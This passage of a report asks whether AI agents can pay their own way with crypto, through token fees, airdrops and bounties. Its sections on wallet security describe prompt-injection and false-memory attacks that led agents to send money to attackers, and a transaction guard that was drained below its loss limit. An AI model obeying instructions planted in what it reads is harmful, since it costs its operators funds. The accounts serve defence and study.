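Even a token that passes this test may earn its creator almost nothing. A $1,000 pool would have to trade about 13 times its value every day to reach $400,000 of trading a month. If half of the pool were in ether, a single $100 purchase would raise the token's price by 44%. Creator earnings are therefore probably even more unequal than the survival figures suggest, with most launches earning a few dollars or less and a handful earning fortunes. An agent could launch 70 tokens and expect one to pass the $1,000 test, but its followers would have less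 reason to care about each new one.

High returns are also poor evidence that a token became popular honestly. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) examined 707 memecoins with high returns and found at least one anomaly in 412 (58%). In 385 cases, ownership was alarmingly concentrated, with the top ten holders owning 78% of the supply on average. An anomaly doesn't prove manipulation, but an honest agent shouldn't expect attention alone to produce returns like these.

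The TRUMP memecoin had far more attention than any agent's token, and most of its buyers still lost money. The Block's *Nearly 1 million wallets are down $3.81 billion on Trump's memecoin* reports figures from the analytics firm Nansen up to the end of June 2026. Of about 1.48 million wallets that had bought the token, 988,905 were down an average of about $3,850. Another 492,285, mostly early buyers, were up a combined $4.04 billion. The losses include paper losses on tokens still held, whose price had fallen about 97% from its peak.

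A token without a business behind it earns nothing for its holders, so trading only moves money between them, minus fees. If the creator gets half the fees, traders together pay $4,000 a month for an agent to collect $2,000. The agent needs people to keep accepting that loss or believing that somebody else will bear it.

### What airdrops pay

An airdrop rewards use of a service and doesn't require an audience. Luo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms*, estimated the profits from one by Hop Protocol, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. Hop launched its token in June 2022 and rewarded people who had used the service before April. The value of an address's reward was

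330.49 tokens × early multiplier × volume multiplier × $0.1321

where $0.1321 was the token's price at launch. The paper gives a range of 1 to 2 for the early multiplier and 1 to 3 for the volume multiplier, so one address would receive between $44 and $262. An agent that claimed once from each project would need at least eight airdrops like this every month to reach its target income, before paying any fees. (The paper also lists early multipliers as high as 2.6 and rewards of up to $341, which contradicts its stated range, so some of its estimates may be too high.)

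Some people claim tokens through many addresses, posing as many users, which researchers call a Sybil attack. Hop's users reported 3,551 such addresses in 150 groups. Luo and colleagues calculated that 104 of the groups (69.3%) would have made a profit after fees, mostly less than $10,000 each, and that the rest would have lost money. Use of the service counted toward a claim for about nine and a half months, so $10,000 works out to roughly $1,050 a month.

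These profits are hypothetical, because Hop disqualified the addresses from this part of the airdrop. The calculation also assumes that claimants could have sold at the launch price, although thousands of people selling free tokens at once would push the price down. But the sample contains only groups that somebody reported, and claimants who escaped notice may have done better.

Projects now search the public ledger for addresses that share a source of money or behave almost identically, and they use reports from other users as well. LayerZero, which connects blockchains, also invited mass claimants to confess in 2024 in exchange for 15% of what they would have received. In Luo and colleagues' model, an attacker who expects to be caught with probability p should accept a share s when

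s ≥ 1 − p

At 15%, confessing is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is at least 85%, so the threat of exclusion has to provide most of the incentive to confess. An agent that runs copies of itself is especially at risk of exclusion, because the copies would share a source of money and tend to behave alike, even if each had a real use for the service.

### Where a lawful launch becomes unlawful

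Creating a token is not in itself illegal in the United States. The main question is whether the token is sold as a security, like a company share. A seller of securities must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. Courts usually apply the test from *SEC v. Howey*, a 1946 Supreme Court case. Under this test, a token is sold as a security if buyers invest money in a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others.

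In February 2025, SEC staff took the view that sales of typical memecoins don't meet this test, because buyers rely on speculation and popularity rather than anyone's work. The statement doesn't bind courts, and it doesn't cover a security that is merely labelled a memecoin.

An agent that wants to fund itself could easily end up issuing a security. The best reason it can give people to buy its token is that it will keep working and that its work will make the token more valuable, and a token sold on that basis is close to the definition of a security. CLAWD has mechanisms for buying back and destroying tokens, which could support the price but don't alone make it a security. But an agent that promised buyers a profit from its future projects would have a much weaker claim to the memecoin exception than one that told jokes and collected fees.

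Fraud is illegal whether or not a token is a security. Someone who launches a token and lies about who is behind it, hides how much of it they own or fakes demand may be breaking general fraud laws. If an agent did this, prosecutors would look for the person who ran it, since they can't prosecute software.

Insider buying is harder to classify. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) describes purchases of nearly $2.6 million of MELANIA, a memecoin promoted by Melania Trump, in the minutes before its public announcement. Insiders made about $100 million by selling at the peak, and the token lost about 90% of its value within weeks. Stock-market rules against insider trading apply to securities, so if MELANIA isn't one, a case would have to rest on other laws and on what the insiders told buyers or hid from them.

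The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation is a more basic obstacle. It generally requires anyone offering a token to the public to be a legal person and, for larger offers, to publish a disclosure document. A company could launch a token on an agent's behalf, but an agent that nobody owned could not meet the legal-person requirement.

### When every agent has a token

Some people think an agent doesn't need a product or a trading edge because buyers are paying for its novelty. The memecoin GOAT supports this view. Blockworks' timeline suggests that investors could justify choosing it over millions of other memecoins because AI agents had spent months developing its story.

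On 20 October 2024 Truth Terminal misspelled "groups", and many followers concluded that a human was writing the posts. GOAT fell by nearly 60%, to $0.21, before recovering to $0.39. Ayrey said the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads X. The buyers who panicked probably misunderstood the mistake, but their reaction suggests that much of the price depended on the belief that an AI was writing the posts.

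An AI with its own token was unusual in 2024 but no longer so by early 2026. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) analysed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and assigned 18% of the content, or 19,121 items, to a theme covering tokens, markets and trading. One agent wrote that it wanted "to be the first agent to pay my own server bills". People can tell their agents what to post, so such posts are weak evidence of what agents would do on their own, but better evidence that the idea of a self-funding agent had become common. DeFi Prime lists four services, including Bankr and Clanker, that give agents ready-made tools for tasks such as launching a memecoin with a single prompt.

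If more agents launched tokens, they would have to share the same traders. Suppose people trade $100 million of agent tokens a month and creators receive 0.5%. The $500,000 in fees would support 250 agents at the target income, but 10,000 agents would average only $50 each. Low returns wouldn't necessarily discourage new launches, because a launch costs so little that even a tiny chance of success can seem worth it. Arbitrage bots fill Base with failed transactions for the same reason.

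An average of $50 would also hide large differences. Bitquery's *LOBSTARWILDE (Lobstar Wilde) Token on Solana* lists one of several tokens that share Lobstar Wilde's name, with a total value of $2,390. Its ten most recent trades had all taken place within about 70 seconds, more than ten hours earlier, and totaled about $717. A 0.5% creator fee on those trades would be less than $4. The LOBSTAR token that the agent gave away had a total value of more than $8 million at the price Whale Alert used.

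Imitators easily copied the name but didn't attract the audience, so a particular agent's following may keep its value after agents in general stop being a novelty. Truth Terminal had been posting for months and had Andreessen's support before GOAT appeared, and CLAWD's agent had the backing of a well-known developer. An agent with no sponsor would have to pay for its computing while it competed with thousands of others to build an audience.

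The launch platforms are in a safer position, since they can earn fees whichever agent is popular. As CLAWD levelled off at around $30 million in January 2026, Bankr's own token rose 34% in a day and Clanker's rose 24%.

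## Whether an agent can keep what it earns

An agent that collects $2,000 in fees or bounties satisfies premise 2 for a month. Premise 3 requires the money to still be in its wallet when the next bill arrives, which depends on who else can move the money and whether somebody can trick the agent into sending it away.

### Control and ownership

To control its funds, an agent must be able to sign transactions and stop others from signing them. An agent whose private key sits in an ordinary file on someone else's server can sign but can't stop others from signing, so it can hold coins without giving a name but can't be sure of keeping them.

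Legal ownership is separate from control of the key. A thief who copies a key can move the coins without owning them, and someone who loses the only copy still legally owns the coins, though nobody can move them. Software generally can't own property, so an agent with complete control of a wallet would still have no legal claim against anyone who robbed it. A court deciding whose money was in the wallet would look for a person or company, most likely the operator.

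### Four ways to hold the key

In the simplest arrangement, a human operator holds the key to the agent's wallet or runs the machine that stores it. Conway Research's *automaton*, an open-source program for agents meant to cover their own costs, generates a wallet the first time someone runs it. Whoever runs the program can presumably read the key, and can stop any payment by switching off the machine or moving the money first.

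A wallet company can instead hold the key and sign for the agent within limits that the customer sets. The customer can stop a payment by lowering the limit, and the company can stop it by refusing to sign, whether by choice or under a government order. But limits also protect the agent. With a limit of $100 a day, a thief who deceives the agent can take at most $100 a day until somebody notices, though an agent without an operator may have nobody to notice.

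Several parties can share control through a multi-signature wallet, a smart contract that pays only when enough of its keyholders have signed. If a payment needs m of n signatures, any n − m + 1 keyholders can block it. In a two-of-three wallet, no single keyholder, including the agent, can move the money alone, and if one key is lost, the other two keyholders still can. Marino and Juels suggest requiring a signature from a human or a more trusted agent. An ownerless agent could give the other keys to copies of itself, but a trick that fooled one copy would probably fool the others.

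An agent comes closest to exclusive control of its money when its wallet's key is sealed in secure hardware. Autonomys' *An AI agent that manages its own compute and remembers itself* describes the Funding Agent, which runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor, on a service called Secret Network. The wallet's key is generated there, and according to Autonomys no human ever sees it. If so, no person can sign for the agent or veto its payments. But if the host switches off the machine and the key exists nowhere else, no one can spend the money.

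This protection depends on the hardware being secure. In 2022 security researchers attacked the secure processors that Secret Network then used and extracted the master key that protected its private transactions. Somebody also has to decide whether the sealed program can be changed. If its developer can replace it, the developer can write a version that sends the money away, but if nobody can replace it, its bugs can't be fixed.

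A stablecoin's issuer can still freeze the agent's address under all four arrangements. Secure hardware also can't stop the agent itself from signing a bad payment, which is how the two best-known losses happened.

### Lobstar Wilde's tip

*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* is the fullest account of the mistake made by the AI agent Lobstar Wilde. Nik Pash, the engineer who built the agent, wrote it under the name pashpashpash. In February 2026 he gave the agent $50,000 in cryptocurrency, an account on X and access to trading services. Strangers launched a token called LOBSTAR in its name, sent it 5% of the supply and directed the trading fees to its wallet. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars of LOBSTAR and sent it to people who begged in its replies.

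Then its session crashed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit. The agent's software normally prompts it to write down important facts before discarding old messages, but the crash prevented this. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It relearned its habit of giving away tokens from them, but not that it already held about 52 million. When a stranger asked for 4 SOL (about $320) to treat his uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR. It checked its balance only after the purchase, assumed it had just bought all 52 million tokens, and sent them all.

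Marino and Juels put the intended tip at $100. Estimates of the tokens' paper value range from about $250,000, in ForkLog, to $450,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the recipient sold all of them within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, whereas Whale Alert reported that he sold only part. Even $40,000 would have covered the target income for 20 months.

Nobody had attacked the agent. It could have avoided the loss by comparing its balance before and after the purchase, and a $500 cap on transfers would have made the mistake harmless.

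### Who gave AIXBT its orders

AIXBT, a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets, sent about 55 ether to an attacker on 18 March 2025. Marino and Juels attribute the loss to command injection. But the bot's maintainer, who goes by 0rxbt, blamed unauthorised access to its dashboard and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* reports that the attacker got into the dashboard at 2 a.m. and queued two fraudulent prompts telling the agent to transfer 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,200.

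Both explanations could be true if the intruder first broke into the control panel and then used it to give the agent instructions. In that case, training the model to distrust strangers would not have helped, because the instructions came through the channel its operators used. This is the most likely version, but the evidence is mainly the team's own account, and the team had an interest in protecting its token, whose price fell more than 21% that day. The Block noted that no detailed technical breakdown had appeared. The team moved the keys afterwards, which suggests that people had access to them all along.

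A theft in May 2026 is a clearer case of deceiving an agent with a message. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker posted a prompt in Morse code on X that led Grok and Bankr's bot to transfer 3 billion DRB, worth $150,000 to $200,000 on paper. Bankr had launched the token at Grok's suggestion.

### How often attacks succeed

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that an agent reads while doing something else. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents in commerce, points out that token names, contract descriptions, transaction memos and messages from another agent during a negotiation can all carry such instructions. An agent that trades or takes on jobs can't avoid reading text like this.

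In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked an agent built with ElizaOS. They replied to one of its posts on X, asking it to transfer 0.001 ether to their "other account", and it did. It also followed a similar request to send real money on the main Ethereum network. ElizaOS hides the private key from the language model, but the attackers didn't need the key because the model could call the tool that sends money.

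Marking outside text as untrusted stopped this attack, so Patlan and colleagues attacked the agent's memory instead. They posted a false history of transfers on Discord, a chat service, in the format of the agent's own records. The agent stored it, and when a user later asked on X for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attackers' address.

The team then built a benchmark of more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks and more than 500 attacks. Prompt injection almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models they tested, but false memories still succeeded 55.1% of the time. Training a small open-weight model on examples of such attacks worked better than warnings, reducing the number that succeeded from 103 of 121 to 2. These were one-step tasks, though, and an agent that runs a business has to do longer ones.

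Newer models seem harder to fool. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model control of a test wallet and planted injections in six of ten tasks. Opus resisted five and failed on one, a set of instructions that named a fake bridge, which is a contract that claimed to move coins to another blockchain but sent them to the attacker. Haiku made the same mistake and reported that it had also tried to follow two other injections before a safety filter stopped it. Each model had one attempt per task and knew it was being tested, so the real failure rates could be higher.

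### Checking a payment before it goes out

*Proof-Gated Signing* mainly tests ways of catching a bad transaction after an attacker has fooled the agent. Ghosh wrote 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of which would cause a loss if nothing stopped them.

| Check | Harmful scenarios stopped | Honest scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved addresses and contracts | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Simulating the transaction first | 57.9% | 97.5% |
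| Review by a second language model (120 scenarios) | 58.3% | 85% |
| Ghosh's full guard | 93.6% | 97.5% |

Simulation did badly because the blockchain can change between the check and the payment. For example, an attacker can offer a legitimate exchange contract, wait for the check to pass and then replace the contract's code. Seeing the simulation made the second model worse at catching this trick. It approved two of five such transactions without the simulation and all five with it.

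Ghosh's guard also simulates the transaction, but it then attaches conditions, such as the least that the wallet must receive. The wallet cancels the whole transaction if any condition fails. For an ordinary swap, the guard permits a loss of up to

3% × value sent + $25

to allow for fees and price movements. An attacker who stays below that limit can steal a little at a time. In nine of the ten scenarios of this kind, the guard allowed the swaps until the session's losses approached a separate budget of $5,000, and the attacker took up to $4,760. That would pay for more than two months of computing, so a self-supporting agent would need a much tighter budget. Ghosh designed both the attacks and the guard, and warns against reading the results as a forecast for real attacks.

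The guard works only if it holds the signing key, because an agent that can sign for itself can skip the check. A human operator can easily arrange this, but without an operator it is hard to decide who may change the rules. If the agent can add payees to the approved list, an attacker can persuade it to add one. Without that power, the agent may be unable to pay a new supplier when its old supplier closes the agent's account. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* also recommends an independent check on risky actions or, alternatively, the user's confirmation, but an ownerless agent has no user to ask.

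### Why small error rates are expensive

If each payment has an independent probability p of losing the whole balance, the chance of getting through n payments is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, an agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 payments. If it makes 1,000 a month, its chance of lasting a year is about six in a million. For a 90% chance of surviving the first 1,000 payments, it would need an error rate of about one in 9,500.

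Most of this risk exists because the payments can't be reversed. If a bank could recover the money in 19 of every 20 such cases, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 payments would rise from 37% to 95%.

The agent can limit the damage by keeping most of its money in a second wallet, from which a simple program transfers a fixed sum to its spending wallet each week. If an error costs it only the $200 in its spending wallet, then at the same error rate it would lose an average of $200 over 1,000 payments, a tenth of the target income. The agent can absorb that loss, provided that nothing it reads can make the program release more. It could also make fewer payments by buying computing a month at a time, but it would lose more if the seller closed its account.

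The formula treats errors as random, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1.7% chance of working, as with Patlan and colleagues' retrained model, and the attempts were independent, about 40 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Replying to an agent on X is free. If the model is open-weight, the attacker can also test attacks privately on a copy and send only the ones that work.

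### Agents with a bill to pay

Some projects claim that an agent already supports itself. Bankless describes Conway's Automaton, the program that generates its own wallet, as an agent that spends less when its balance runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. This design doesn't show that any automaton has covered its costs. EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* makes a stronger claim about Sovra, a cartoon-drawing agent that, according to the company that built it, grows its own funds and reinvests its revenue without human help. Reinvesting revenue doesn't show that Sovra brings in more than it costs to run.

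The experiments with published figures are mostly tiny, and their results are poor. Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself* is a funding application from a person in Poland who gave an agent a server and 21.5 USDC in August 2026. After a month the wallet held 22.61 USDC, a gain of $1.11, while the server cost an estimated $10 a day, or about $300 for the month. The applicant calls this 125 times short, but the server cost was about 270 times the gain. The agent submitted 50 bounty entries, had none rejected and came first twice, once against 128 people. All its income came from bounties that humans had posted.

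The applicant then counted what other sellers were earning. On 21 August, the registry of services that accept x402 payments had 15,155 listings and had recorded about $32,000 in sales over 30 days, 68% of which went to a single seller of gift cards. Forkast estimated genuine x402 trade at about $32,000 a day, so the registry may miss many sales. By the registry's figures, the median listing made two cents, and all the sellers except the gift card seller shared about $10,000 a month. An agent would need a fifth of that trade to reach the target income.

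Other agents have done little better:

- samiopenlife, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, reports one paying client in 79 days on a budget of $30 a day. Two writing platforms closed the agent's accounts without explanation.
- kai-agent-free (2026), in *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent*, reports no revenue after a friend supplied a server and about $10 in SOL.
- kai-familiar, in *Agent Economics*, lists gifts of about 19,950 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin), or roughly $20 if a bitcoin is worth $100,000. Micropayments brought in another 9 satoshis, less than a cent. The operator pays for the model calls.

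A wallet's balance alone also doesn't show that an agent earned anything. Dutch AI Agency's *We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we're two* reports that the agents' shared wallet started with €100 in USDC and held 113.89 USDC on 2 May 2026. That is probably close to what €100 was worth in dollars, and the wallet's public history includes top-ups.

These experiments are weak tests of what agents can earn, since hobbyists ran most of them on very small budgets. The Manifund applicant concedes that one agent may fail because of its own flaws rather than a flaw in the idea. Still, the best result among the experiments that tried to sell work was $50 in 79 days.

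Lobstar Wilde did far better by attracting attention. pashpashpash reports that the agent's wallet grew from $50,000 to over $300,000 in three days, even after the accidental gift, because the mistake led people to trade LOBSTAR and the agent received the fees. That balance would have covered the target income for more than twelve years if the agent could have spent all of it. But Pash supplied the first $50,000 and ran the agent, so he could have ended the experiment at any time. The Funding Agent's creators have less control over its wallet because no person can read the key, but the money comes from users' contributions.
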